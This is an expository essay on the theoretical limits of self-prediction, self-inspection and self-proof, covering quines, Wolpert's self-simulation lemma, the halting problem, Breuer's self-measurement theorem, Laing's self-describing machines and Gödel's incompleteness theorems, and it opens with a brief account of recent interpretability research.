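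The largest efforts to give a complete account of trained networks have recently changed course. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now gives priority to safety work that should produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic also made the change because it needed tools to investigate and catch unwanted behaviour in its current models. The change is therefore weak evidence that no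 short account exists, though it shows that a well-funded team with access to every weight has not found one.

Translating a network's momentary activity into words has gone better, although Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn a list of numbers from inside the original model into a short text, and a second copy to recover the numbers from that text. Both copies scored higher when the recovered numbers were closer to the originals. The text is a description in the strict sense because it has a stated decoder, although the decoder recovers the numbers only approximately. It covers one moment of the model's activity and none of its weights. Such a short text is sufficient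 because of the decoder, which started out as a copy of the entire model.

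## Simulating oneself and predicting one's own behaviour

If a system is deterministic and nothing outside interferes with it, a computer with a complete description of its rules and present state can predict what it will do next by simulating it, working through its changes in order. If the computer is part of the system, the simulation has to include the computer.

Suppose a laptop in a sealed room holds the laws of physics and a full record of the room, and starts to calculate what the room will be like in an hour. The simulated room contains a simulated laptop that is also simulating the room, so that simulation contains a third laptop, and so on without end. This is Royce's map with calculations in place of drawings, and it suggests that the laptop can never finish. The laptop also seems to need more computing power than it has, since it must reproduce everything it does and also track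 the rest of the room.

### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer can nevertheless calculate the complete state of a world that contains it. The paper appeared in the Journal of Physics: Complexity in November 2025, and its title refers to the idea that our universe is a simulation on somebody's computer. The proof covers any world that meets three assumptions:

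- The world consists of a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings have a finite number of possible states, and the computer can add memory whenever it runs short.
- Time passes in steps, and a program could calculate the state of the whole world at any later step from its state at the start.
- The computer is universal. It starts with a program in its memory and reads in the state of its surroundings as data.

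Let w0 be the state of the surroundings at the start, n the program in the computer, and Δt the number of steps to look ahead. Then g(Δt, w0, n) is the state of the whole world, computer included, after Δt steps. T^n(w0) is the output of program n when its input is w0. Wolpert's self-simulation lemma is that for any Δt there is a program `n*` such that, whatever w0 is,

`T^n*(w0) = g(Δt, w0, n*)`

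The left side is the output of the program `n*`, and the right side is the state of the world after Δt steps if its computer starts with that program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, even though `n*` appears on both sides, because for a fixed Δt, g is a computable function of a program and one other input. In effect, `n*` is the instruction "take your own text, calculate the state after Δt steps of a world whose computer starts with this text, and output the result".

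In Wolpert's example, someone loads the program onto a laptop, enters the state of everything else in the world, including the person at the keyboard, and then isolates the laptop. The laptop is certain to stop after a finite time. Its output is the joint state of the laptop and everything else at a chosen moment, Δt ahead, which may show the laptop still partway through this calculation. Predicting further ahead generally requires a different program, because Δt is written into the program.

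Wolpert also proved that the answer always arrives after the moment it describes. If the laptop had finished by then, its memory at that moment would hold a record of the surroundings and a record of that same memory, so it would contain all of itself and something more. The size argument rules this out for any finite memory. A later answer avoids the problem because the laptop can add memory in the meantime.

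The delay also explains why the nested simulations are not a problem. Suppose the laptop takes a billion steps a second and simulates its world at a tenth of the world's speed. After an hour it has simulated six minutes, in which the simulated laptop has simulated 36 seconds, and so on. The thirteenth simulated laptop has not yet completed a step. Royce's map had no last copy because he assumed that space is infinitely divisible, whereas a calculation can't be divided into parts smaller than a step.

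Some programs satisfy the lemma with almost no simulation. One of Wolpert's examples reads in the state of its surroundings and then counts steps until the chosen moment. Afterwards it records its own state at that moment, which is easy because it had only been counting, and calculates the rest of the world from the starting data. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. A laptop that repeats the procedure over short intervals is always calculating, and it produces a series of complete states of its world, each after it has occurred.

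The program `n*` can be short if the rules of the world are simple, because it needs only those rules, the value of Δt and the code that supplies its own text. But the laptop also has to store the state of its surroundings, which may be very long. Wolpert allows the "world" to be a simplified part of a universe, and leaves open whether our universe meets the assumptions.

### A program that does the opposite

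Wolpert's laptop gets its answer too late to act on it. A system that got its answer earlier could do something other than what the answer predicted, and this possibility can be used to prove that no predictor is always right.

Suppose someone offers a function `P` that takes the text of any program and always returns an answer: 1 if the program will print 1, and 0 if it will not. The following program prints the digit that `P` rules out:

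```
s='t="s=%r;exec(s)"%s;print(1-P(t))';exec(s)
```

This is the program that counted its own characters, with `len(t)` replaced by `1-P(t)`. The definition of `P` can also go inside the quotation marks, to make the program complete. The program rebuilds its own text, runs `P` on it, and subtracts the answer from 1. It prints 0 if `P` returns 1, and 1 if `P` returns 0, so `P` is wrong in both cases.

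If `P` works in the obvious way, by running the program and waiting for the result, it never returns an answer for the contrary program. The contrary program runs `P`, which runs the contrary program, and so on. Wolpert's laptop only had to reach a fixed moment, whereas here the predictor and the program each have to wait for the other to finish.

A programmer could make `P` stop after a million steps and return 0. The contrary program would print 1 shortly afterwards, and `P` would be wrong. A second predictor with a limit of a trillion steps would predict this program correctly, but not the contrary program built from the second predictor. Each program has a correct predictor, because either a function that always returns 0 or one that always returns 1 will be right about it, but no single predictor is correct for every program.

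If the contrary program has a deadline, a predictor can be right about it, but only after the program has printed its output. Suppose the program prints 0 if `P` has not returned an answer by the millionth step. Any answer that `P` returns before then is wrong, so if `P` is right about this program, it must still be running when the program prints. Someone who runs `P` separately and waits longer can get the correct answer.

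### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No predictor can solve it for every program, and this is the best-known limit on prediction. To prove it, we change the contrary program's last instruction so that the program loops forever if the predictor's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever. We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a program that is still running after a year may stop a second later or never.

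Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as computing factorials correctly. No test can determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives this from the recursion theorem in a few lines. If there were such a test, a program could run it on its own text. It could then behave like a program that lacks the property if the result is yes, and like one that has it if the result is no, so the test is wrong about it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text itself, such as being under 100 characters long, which a program can easily check.

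Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can determine from a world's rules whether that world can simulate itself. He argues that we could never rule out that our universe contains a simulation of itself that is accurate until some future moment and bound to go wrong after it.

These theorems explain why a system can have its own text and still lack a reliable way to find out what it will do. Many programs are still predictable. For example, the character counter prints 44 every time, so we know its output without running it again.

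### How quickly a system can predict itself

It is always possible to compute whether a program stops within a given number of steps. For a limit of a million steps, one can run the program for a million steps and see whether it stops. A general method that is always faster than this would be more useful.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a question before a deadline, where failing to answer in time counts as no. Lloyd uses a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no method can always find a decider's answer within the deadline. Each decider has a number, which can be used as a question. If such a method existed, we could build a contrary decider that takes any decider's number as its question, finds that decider's answer to the same number, and gives the opposite. Reversing an answer takes almost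 no time, so the contrary decider would meet the deadline and have a number of its own. Given that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

Every general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the contrary answers can be computed in roughly the square of the time limit, or about a trillion steps for a limit of a million.

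The limit applies only sometimes, because many decisions can be predicted by a shortcut. A program might calculate for an hour and then print 0 regardless of the result, and anyone who reads its last line can predict its output at once. Lloyd writes that for years he studied the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe before ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos, feeling each time that anything was possible, while his wife always knew what he would order. He concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". That may be true of a step-by-step simulation, but predicting a single decision can take much less work.

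Calude and colleagues give a shorter argument that no predictor can outrun every computation. On any machine, each output has a fastest program. A universal predictor on the same machine would have to produce that output sooner. But the predictor together with its input is also a program for that output, so it can't be faster than the fastest one. This argument covers only computations that are already as fast as possible, so a predictor could still outrun a slower program.

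In *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, Sung (2026) tries to calculate the delay exactly. Sung argues that checking whether an arbitrary machine stops within T steps takes at least T + 1 steps, because the checker must follow all T steps and then use one more to give its answer. Sung concludes that a machine limited to T steps can't make this check on itself, although each extra step of running time settles one more step of its history.

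Sung's proof assumes that nobody can learn the result without following every step. Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it better supports a general limit. Sung's conclusion is also false for some machines. For example, a program that prints "this program stops within a thousand steps" and stops after ten steps prints a correct prediction of its own behaviour before it stops.

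### Forecasts of human choices

Philosophers made similar arguments while debating free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no machine could fully predict its own future, even in a world of classical physics. Part of his case was that a machine can't describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. Quines and Wolpert's lemma weaken this part, since a program can work with its own complete text, and an answer that arrives late can cover the calculation that produced it.

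Popper also used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. But a designer can build a machine that responds to every such question with an error message, and that response is easy to predict. Popper concluded from his arguments that the world is not deterministic. This doesn't follow, because an observer outside the world might predict the machine perfectly, in which case the machine's position within the world, not the laws of nature, would prevent it from predicting itself.

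A different problem arises when a system can respond to a forecast of its behaviour. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters the prediction "green", the box flashes red, and when someone enters "red", it flashes green. The box is easy to build and completely deterministic. Yet if a predictor with perfect knowledge of physics has to enter its forecast before the box acts, the forecast will be wrong. More time and computing power would not help, because any forecast it enters causes the opposite result. Even if it calculates that it will enter "green" and that the box will then flash red, it cannot enter "red" without making the box flash green.

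The same predictor could write a correct forecast and seal it in an envelope. An announced forecast can also be correct if the listener hears it and then does what it predicted. For example, if a box flashes whatever colour it receives as a forecast, every forecast it receives will be correct.

Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. The facts a predictor has collected fix the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and local facts can't establish that nothing else does.

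The brain researcher Donald MacKay asked in 1960 whether a person would be right to accept a forecast of her own choice. Suppose a scientist with complete knowledge of her brain forecasts that she will choose porridge over prunes. If she comes to believe the forecast, her brain changes, and the description used to make the forecast is out of date. The scientist could make a second forecast that allows for the effect of her belief. But that forecast describes her brain correctly only if she believes it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. The forecast of an eclipse is different, because anyone who accepts the theory and the data ought to accept the date. MacKay concluded that a person making a free choice is never obliged in this way to accept a forecast of it, even if her brain is as deterministic as the solar system.

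His argument works for a complete description of her brain, because any new belief must change her brain, but it is weaker for a forecast of her choice alone. If she loves porridge and hates prunes, she will choose porridge whether or not she believes the forecast, and she would be wrong to reject it. Unpredictability also probably doesn't amount to freedom. Nobody thinks Ismael's box is free, even though it can't be told correctly what it is about to do. Someone who helps a neighbour repair a shed may act freely even if everybody expected them to help.

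According to notes by Rudy Rucker that Calude and colleagues quote, Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. He inferred that the theory exists but that no mischievous person will ever learn it. He compared this to time travel, which he thought possible although nobody will ever manage to kill his past self.

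The contrary program contains its own rules in full. A less drastic conclusion, then, is that perhaps a mischievous person could also learn the whole theory, but couldn't get a correct forecast from it in time to defy the forecast. Gödel saw no conflict between free will and complete self-knowledge, because he thought people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

Lloyd uses the limits on self-prediction to explain why people feel free. Even if a person's brain is deterministic, she can't in general find out what she will decide without going through the decision or something equally laborious. Lloyd proposes a test with four questions:

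1. Am I something that makes decisions?
2. Do I make them by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of others, at least partly?
4. Can I predict my decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe in her own free will, and Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could meet these criteria. The explanation is plausible for hard decisions. But Lloyd also claims that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, which goes too far. The theorems rule out a method that predicts every decision, but a person without such a method can still predict some of her decisions, such as what she will have for lunch.

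### What a faster computer would change

Lloyd also imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works and shows her the decision before she makes it. None of these theorems rules that out. If a system's forecast of itself would come too late, a faster machine outside the system could produce it early, though extra speed doesn't help when the forecast is impossible.

| Prediction | Would a much faster computer outside the system help? |
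|---|---|
| The state of a world like Wolpert's at a fixed moment | Yes, the answer could come before that moment |
| Whether a given program stops within a million steps | Yes, the answer could come before the program has finished |
| Whether a given program ever stops | No, there is still no method that works for every program |
| Which light Ismael's box will flash, if the box receives the forecast first | No, every forecast is wrong |

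In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a borderline case in which the predictor doesn't have to reveal its forecast. The subject has the same information, calculates the forecast independently and does the opposite. Speed matters in this case, because a subject who doesn't finish the calculation in time can't defy the forecast.

### One construction behind quines and impossibility proofs

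The recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text, while the halting problem limits what anyone can learn from that text. Their proofs are closely related. In 1969 William Lawvere showed that many results of both kinds follow from a single argument, which Yanofsky restates using ordinary sets and functions.

Imagine a table with a column for every program in some list and a row for every program's text. Each entry is the program's answer, 0 or 1, when that text is its input. A corner of the table might look like this:

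| Input | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Diagonal switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| Text 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

The entries in bold form the diagonal, where each program receives its own text. Switching those digits gives the last column. This column differs from program 1 in the first row, from program 2 in the second, and so on, so no program on the list produces it. Georg Cantor used this construction in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. With other entries in the table, the same construction proves that no program can solve the halting problem.

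The proof needs a change that alters every possible entry, so the change must have no fixed points, which are values it leaves the same. Switching 0 and 1 is one such change.

Now suppose the changed diagonal is already in the table, as the column of some program t. Its entry in row t is then both the original diagonal entry and the changed one, so the change leaves that entry as it was and must have a fixed point.

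Quines come from this second case. Each program now outputs the text of another program, and each entry in the table is the behaviour of that other program. The change can be any computable rule for rewriting programs. A computer can run a program on its own text and rewrite the output, so the changed diagonal belongs to some program in the table. The fixed point is a program that behaves exactly like its rewritten version, as in the recursion theorem. If the rule replaces each program with one that prints that program's text, the fixed point prints its own text.

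Yanofsky also shows that the changed entries don't have to be on the diagonal. Changing at least one entry in every column is enough for an impossibility proof. Yanofsky also asks whether self-reference is essential to these results.

Even the rule "print the other digit" has a fixed point if the table includes programs that never give an answer. A program that runs forever without printing behaves just like its rewritten version, because there is no digit to switch. This happens when a predictor runs the contrary program to see what it will print, and neither program ever finishes.

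## Finding out one's own structure by looking inward

A quine has its own text because a programmer put it there, and von Neumann's machine has a tape because a designer wrote one. Calude and colleagues call such a self-description passive, since an outside agent supplies it, and call one active if the system obtains it by inspecting itself. They trace the distinction to von Neumann and argue that a system that can hold a passive self-description can't, in general, obtain one actively.

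Kleene's recursion theorem doesn't help a running program that lacks access to its own text. It provides a different program that does the same job and has its own text. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the theorem to prove that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself, but adds that obtaining the theory is "an altogether different issue".

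Calude and colleagues argue that self-inspection can fail because one test may destroy the evidence needed for another, or because no method can always work out a machine's rules from its behaviour.

### A box with two hidden digits

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. The machine below is a simplified example in the same style, not one of Moore's own.

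A box holds two hidden digits, each 0 or 1, so it has four states. It has two buttons and a display. The left button displays the first digit and resets the second to 0. The right button displays the second digit and resets the first to 0.

| Starting state | Left button: display, next state | Right button: display, next state |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, then 00 | 0, then 00 |
| 01 | 0, then 00 | 1, then 01 |
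| 10 | 1, then 10 | 0, then 00 |
| 11 | 1, then 10 | 1, then 01 |

Suppose an experimenter wants to know the box's starting state. Pressing the left button reveals the first digit, but it also puts boxes that started in 00 and 01 into the same state, so no further presses can tell them apart. Pressing the right button erases the first digit in the same way. Every test must begin with one of the two buttons, so every test loses one of the digits.

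This is called computational complementarity. An experimenter can answer either of two questions about a machine's starting state, but no single test answers both. The name comes from quantum physics, where measuring a particle's position precisely rules out measuring its momentum precisely. The box doesn't rely on quantum effects, though, and the experimenter knows all its rules.

The only information lost is about the box's earlier state. Someone who presses the left button and sees a 1 knows that the box is now in state 10, but can't find out whether it started in 10 or 11. A larger machine that contained the box, and could reach it only through the buttons, would have the same problem finding out what that part of itself had held. A designer could solve this by adding a third button that displays both digits and changes nothing, so complementarity limits only some machines.

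### Working out the rules from the behaviour

A system that has no description of its own rules might try to infer them from its behavior. Svozil cites a series of results on this problem, the earliest from a 1967 paper by Mark Gold.

A machine that has printed a thousand 0s may print 0s forever or print a 1 next, so no finite record of its output proves what its rules are. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard. A guesser sees more and more of the output and may change its guess about the rules at any time. It succeeds if it eventually settles on correct rules, even if it can never confirm that it has.

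No computable guesser meets this standard for every machine that keeps printing digits. To defeat a given guesser, we can build a machine that contains a copy of it. Whatever the machine has printed so far, it could continue with endless 0s or with endless 1s. No single guess is right about both, so in at least one case a successful guesser would have to change its guess at some point. The machine tries longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s on its copy until one of them causes a change. It prints that run and starts again. The real guesser then keeps changing its guess for ever. (If no run caused a change, the guesser would be wrong about one of the two endless continuations, and would fail anyway.)

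The result depends on allowing machines of any size. If a machine has no inputs, prints one digit per step and has at most ten states, its first twenty digits determine all the later ones. But even a perfect account of a machine's behaviour may not reveal its program's text. Some lines may not affect the output, so a system has to examine its own parts to find them.

### Where an observer keeps its results

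A system that examines its parts needs somewhere to record what it finds. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

The theorem rests on counting states. Suppose a system consists of eleven switches, and ten of them make up the observer. The system has 2,048 possible states and the observer has 1,024. For each state of the observer, there are two states of the whole system, one with the eleventh switch on and one with it off. The observer is in the same state in both, so it can't tell which one is actual. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* gives the same reason in general terms, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (ways in which it can vary) than the whole system.

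This resembles the size argument but is more generous about memory, since the observer's state counts as a perfect record of itself and takes up no extra space. Even so, there is no room left for the outer switch.

The counting argument requires that something outside the observer can vary while the observer's state stays the same, and that the result of a measurement is part of the observer's state at the moment the result describes. The theorem doesn't depend on particular laws of physics, so it covers classical and quantum systems, deterministic or not.

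An observer can still measure a great deal. Suppose it copies the setting of the outer switch onto its own tenth switch. The two now agree, so the whole has only 1,024 possible states, each with a different state of the observer. If the observer can rely on the copying, it has the complete present state. But overwriting its tenth switch erased part of the earlier state, as happened with the box. The observer also can't tell from its own state whether somebody has flipped the outer switch since.

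The theorem doesn't prevent an observer from recording a summary either. A person can read the temperature of the room she is in, because the reading takes only a few bits. The theorem also doesn't cover past states, which Wolpert's laptop can calculate with more memory. And the states that an observer can't tell apart may differ in unimportant ways, such as the position of one air molecule.

In classical physics the theorem is close to trivial, and *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls its origin obvious. The theorem has more surprising consequences in quantum physics. When an instrument measures a particle that is in a combination of two states, the equations can leave the instrument and the particle in a joint combination of both results. Breuer (1996) argued in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* that the instrument can't determine whether this has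 happened or whether only one result has occurred.

An outside observer could in principle find out whether the superposition has collapsed. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) describes a measurement of the instrument and the particle together. This measurement gives one particular result with certainty if the superposition is still there, and either of two results with equal probability if it has collapsed.

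The same paper questions Breuer's premise that a set of physical states can replace any statement about an experiment, because a formal language may not fully capture an observer's account of an experience. If it can't, Breuer's argument doesn't settle what a conscious observer can know, but the count still applies to any machine whose results are states of its parts.

Self-measurement doesn't avoid the ordinary limits of quantum theory. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that an observer may be able to predict and measure two incompatible quantities but still can't know both at once.

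### A question about one's own answer

An observer that answers one question at a time doesn't have to record a whole state. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) studied what such an observer can answer. His "inference devices" include measuring instruments, computers that make predictions, and records of the past. A device has a setup, which includes the question, and a yes-or-no conclusion.

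Let u be a possible history of the universe, X(u) the device's setup in that history, and Y(u) its conclusion, written as 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "does Γ have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct answer.

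Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. One of the questions is then "is your conclusion no?", and to answer correctly, the device would have to conclude yes exactly when it concludes no. No setup can achieve this, so no device can infer its own conclusion.

The question can also be phrased as one about the world. In a deterministic universe, we can take every state in which the device displays yes and work out the state that each leads to a day later. Asking the device whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that collection amounts to asking whether it will answer no. Wolpert points out that neither unlimited computing power nor a program that already contained the correct answer would help.

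This is the same argument as the one behind the contrary program, but it doesn't assume that the device is a computer. For each device, it constructs a question specifically so that the device can't reliably answer it. Wolpert notes that people often need answers only to a limited set of questions, and proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. The result doesn't rule out a machine that correctly counts its own relays.

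Another device may be able to answer the question that the original one can't. But if we can set up two devices, A and B, independently, they can't each infer the other. Otherwise, we could set up A so that its conclusion always matched B's and B so that its conclusion was always the opposite of A's, which is impossible.

### Whether looking has to disturb

Svozil derives a limit on self-inspection from the disturbance that measurement causes. If measuring a value always changes it, the change has no fixed point, so by the diagonal argument there is some measurement the system can't carry out.

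The assumption is strong because it requires the disturbance to alter every possible value. Ordinary computer memory doesn't satisfy it. Reading a bit drains the electric charge that stores it, but the chip immediately writes the bit back, so the value survives.

Svozil accepts that in classical physics one could, in principle, make the disturbance as small as one likes. His example is two coupled pendulums, a very heavy one representing the observed object and a very light one representing the instrument. In quantum physics the disturbance has a minimum, because the object and the instrument must exchange at least one quantum.

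Popper argued that classical measurements also cause disturbances that nobody can trace. According to *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, physicists usually deal with this by going outside classical mechanics, for instance by using light to find an object's position. The small error then depends on an instrument that a different theory describes.

### Machines that read their own bodies

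Von Neumann used a tape to avoid disturbing a machine's working parts. Richard Laing showed that a machine can do without the tape if its parts stay at rest while it inspects them. In *Automation self-reference* (1977), Laing proved that a machine can obtain a complete description of its own structure by self-inspection, and can store in one part of itself enough information to recover that description. He also designed a machine that reproduces without starting from a description of itself, refuting a conjecture of von Neumann's.

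Laing's machines are strings of simple parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain that one string slides along another, touching it at a single place. Depending on which part is active, the contact can write a 0 or a 1, move the strings along by one place, cut a string, or turn a blank into a new part.

The original machine includes a special constructor, a general constructor and a destroyer. It reproduces as follows:

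1. The special constructor builds a temporary set of tools, including an analyser that can read parts and a second general constructor.
2. The analyser moves along the original machine and identifies its parts one at a time. The other tools use its findings to build an emitter, which is a string that can write out the description.
3. The emitter writes the description.
4. Destroyers remove the emitter and all the temporary tools.
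5. The original general constructor follows the description and builds a second machine.
6. The original destroyer removes the description.

This answers an old objection that the part of a machine that does the perceiving can't perceive itself, so the inspection could never be complete. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) report the objection in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* and reply that several perceiving organs could share the work. Laing's analyser avoids the problem differently, because it isn't part of the machine it describes. The special constructor can build an analyser whenever one is needed, and the analyser can read the special constructor like any other section.

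Inspecting a machine sometimes requires changing it. Freitas and Merkle consider a version of von Neumann's grid in which a machine could send an inspecting arm into another machine. The arm might have to alter cells as it moved through them and then send signals to restore them, much as a memory chip writes back the bits it reads.

Laing's result is compatible with Breuer's theorem. The machine makes the description out of new parts from its surroundings, which serve as added memory. The description covers the machine's structure at rest and leaves out what the parts were doing during the inspection. It also isn't necessarily compact, because it starts as an ordered list of parts that the machine would still have to compress.

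An active self-description has the advantage of being up to date. A machine that copies an inherited tape passes on the original plan, whereas Laing's machine also passes on any changes to its body since it was built, including damage. Peter Silcox, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, warned that a random change might disable a safeguard against evolution, and that all later copies would then lack the safeguard. Laing thought the ability to describe oneself completely would be useful, but that no natural system has it.

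Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian demonstrated part of the idea with a transistor circuit built from LEGO. The circuit contained no stored instructions for building itself. It turned sensor readings of its own layout into commands for a robot, which assembled a replica of the circuit. The self-inspection covered only the circuit, and the robot did not copy itself.

Freitas and Merkle note that self-inspection becomes more difficult as a machine grows more complex, or if it can't come to rest. They quote an engineer's objection that self-inspection may work where each part has a readable serial number, but that sensors could not reach the interior of a solid object with trillions of trillions of parts. A living brain would be hard to inspect because it can't stop working during the inspection and most of its parts are deep inside.

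### What a copy or an outside instrument adds

Two boxes in the same starting state would solve the problem of the hidden digits, because the experimenter could press the left button on one and the right button on the other. Laing used copies in several other designs, which Freitas and Merkle list. In the simplest, an active machine reads an identical passive machine twice and so produces another pair, one active and one passive. In a more ingenious one, a machine follows wired-in instructions to build a duplicate that lacks only the part holding those instructions. The machine then reads the incomplete duplicate, infers what is missing, and builds it.

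A copy helps only if it is accurate, and a machine can't establish this by reading the copy alone. An exact copy may also be impossible, because an unknown quantum state can't be duplicated.

An instrument outside a system can be larger than the system, so Breuer's count doesn't limit what the instrument can record. The limit applies again when the instrument sends its record back to the system, because the system needs room to store it. Storing the record also changes the system, so the record describes an earlier state.

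*Undecidable classical properties of observers* raises a related difficulty for an observer that wants to know whether its own observations are perfect. Only an outsider can test this reliably, but the observer then has to observe the outsider's verdict, and it can't be sure of doing that perfectly either. This is a serious problem for an observer that demands certainty, though one that can tolerate a small error rate can read the verdict several times.

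Most of what people know about the structure of their own brains comes from instruments and from other people's brains. A student can learn from an anatomy textbook roughly where her visual cortex is, without inspecting herself, because human brains are alike in this respect. The textbook can't include the connections that differ from one brain to the next, so to learn those she would need a record of her own brain.

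## Proving which machine one is

Suppose the student gets a perfectly accurate record of her own brain, or a machine gets an equally accurate printout of its own program. The student might still want to prove that the record describes her, or that a reasoner built this way reaches only true conclusions. Theorems of mathematical logic limit what a reasoner can prove about itself, even with a complete description. The standard theories these theorems apply to can give short, complete descriptions of their own axioms and rules.

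### What a theory can't prove about itself

Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has a few axioms about addition and multiplication. It also has a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. In 1931 Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which one can check by calculation in Peano arithmetic. The theory can also express "this formula has a proof in Peano arithmetic".

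The other tool is the fixed-point theorem. For any property of code numbers that the theory can express, the theory proves some sentence equivalent to "this sentence's code number has the property". As in a quine, we start with the formula "filling x into formula number x gives a formula whose code number has the property", and fill in that formula's own code number for x.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent theory with basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. The fixed-point theorem supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in this theory". If the theory proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a calculation that basic arithmetic can express and carry out. That would contradict G, so a consistent theory can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel needed an assumption slightly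 stronger than consistency to show that the theory can't refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser later removed this assumption by using a different sentence. The theory therefore can't settle every question about its own proofs, since whether G has a proof is one of those questions.

The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The argument about G is simple enough for the theory to carry out, so the theory proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent theory can't do. (Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.)

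*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems. Its version of the first theorem covers a theory that can prove little more than the values of individual sums and products and which numbers differ. Its version of the second requires some induction.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on how a theory describes its own proofs. Suppose a proof counts only if no earlier proof establishes the opposite. In a consistent theory, the same statements have proofs as before. But the theory can now prove that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts, because it has a short proof that 0 and 1 are different. It can therefore prove its consistency under this description but not under the ordinary one.

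Löb's theorem is that a theory can prove "if A has a proof, then A" only if it already proves A. To see why, suppose a theory proves "if A has a proof, then A", and add "not A" as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in the original one, which means that adding "not A" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. It follows that the original theory proves A.

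Alfred Tarski proved that a language with basic arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the fixed-point theorem would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. A theory in that language therefore can't even state that everything it proves is true. Gödel thought von Neumann had this theorem in mind when von Neumann compared the length of a machine's description with its behaviour. The theorem also gives another way to prove incompleteness. The language can define which sentences the theory proves but not which sentences are true, so the provable sentences can't be the same as the true ones.

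Yanofsky explains that calling such sentences meaningless, rather than true or false, doesn't solve the problem in ordinary language. The sentence "this sentence is false or meaningless" brings the problem back, because if it is meaningless, then it is true.

### Lucas, Penrose and the missing premise

In 1961 the British philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind. Every program that lists theorems corresponds to a formal theory. If the program is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't prove. But a person, Lucas argued, can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*.

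The standard reply is that Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. Paul Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) makes the point with an imaginary machine named Maud, which can carry out the argument on itself. To prove more than Maud can, Lucas must know that Maud is consistent.

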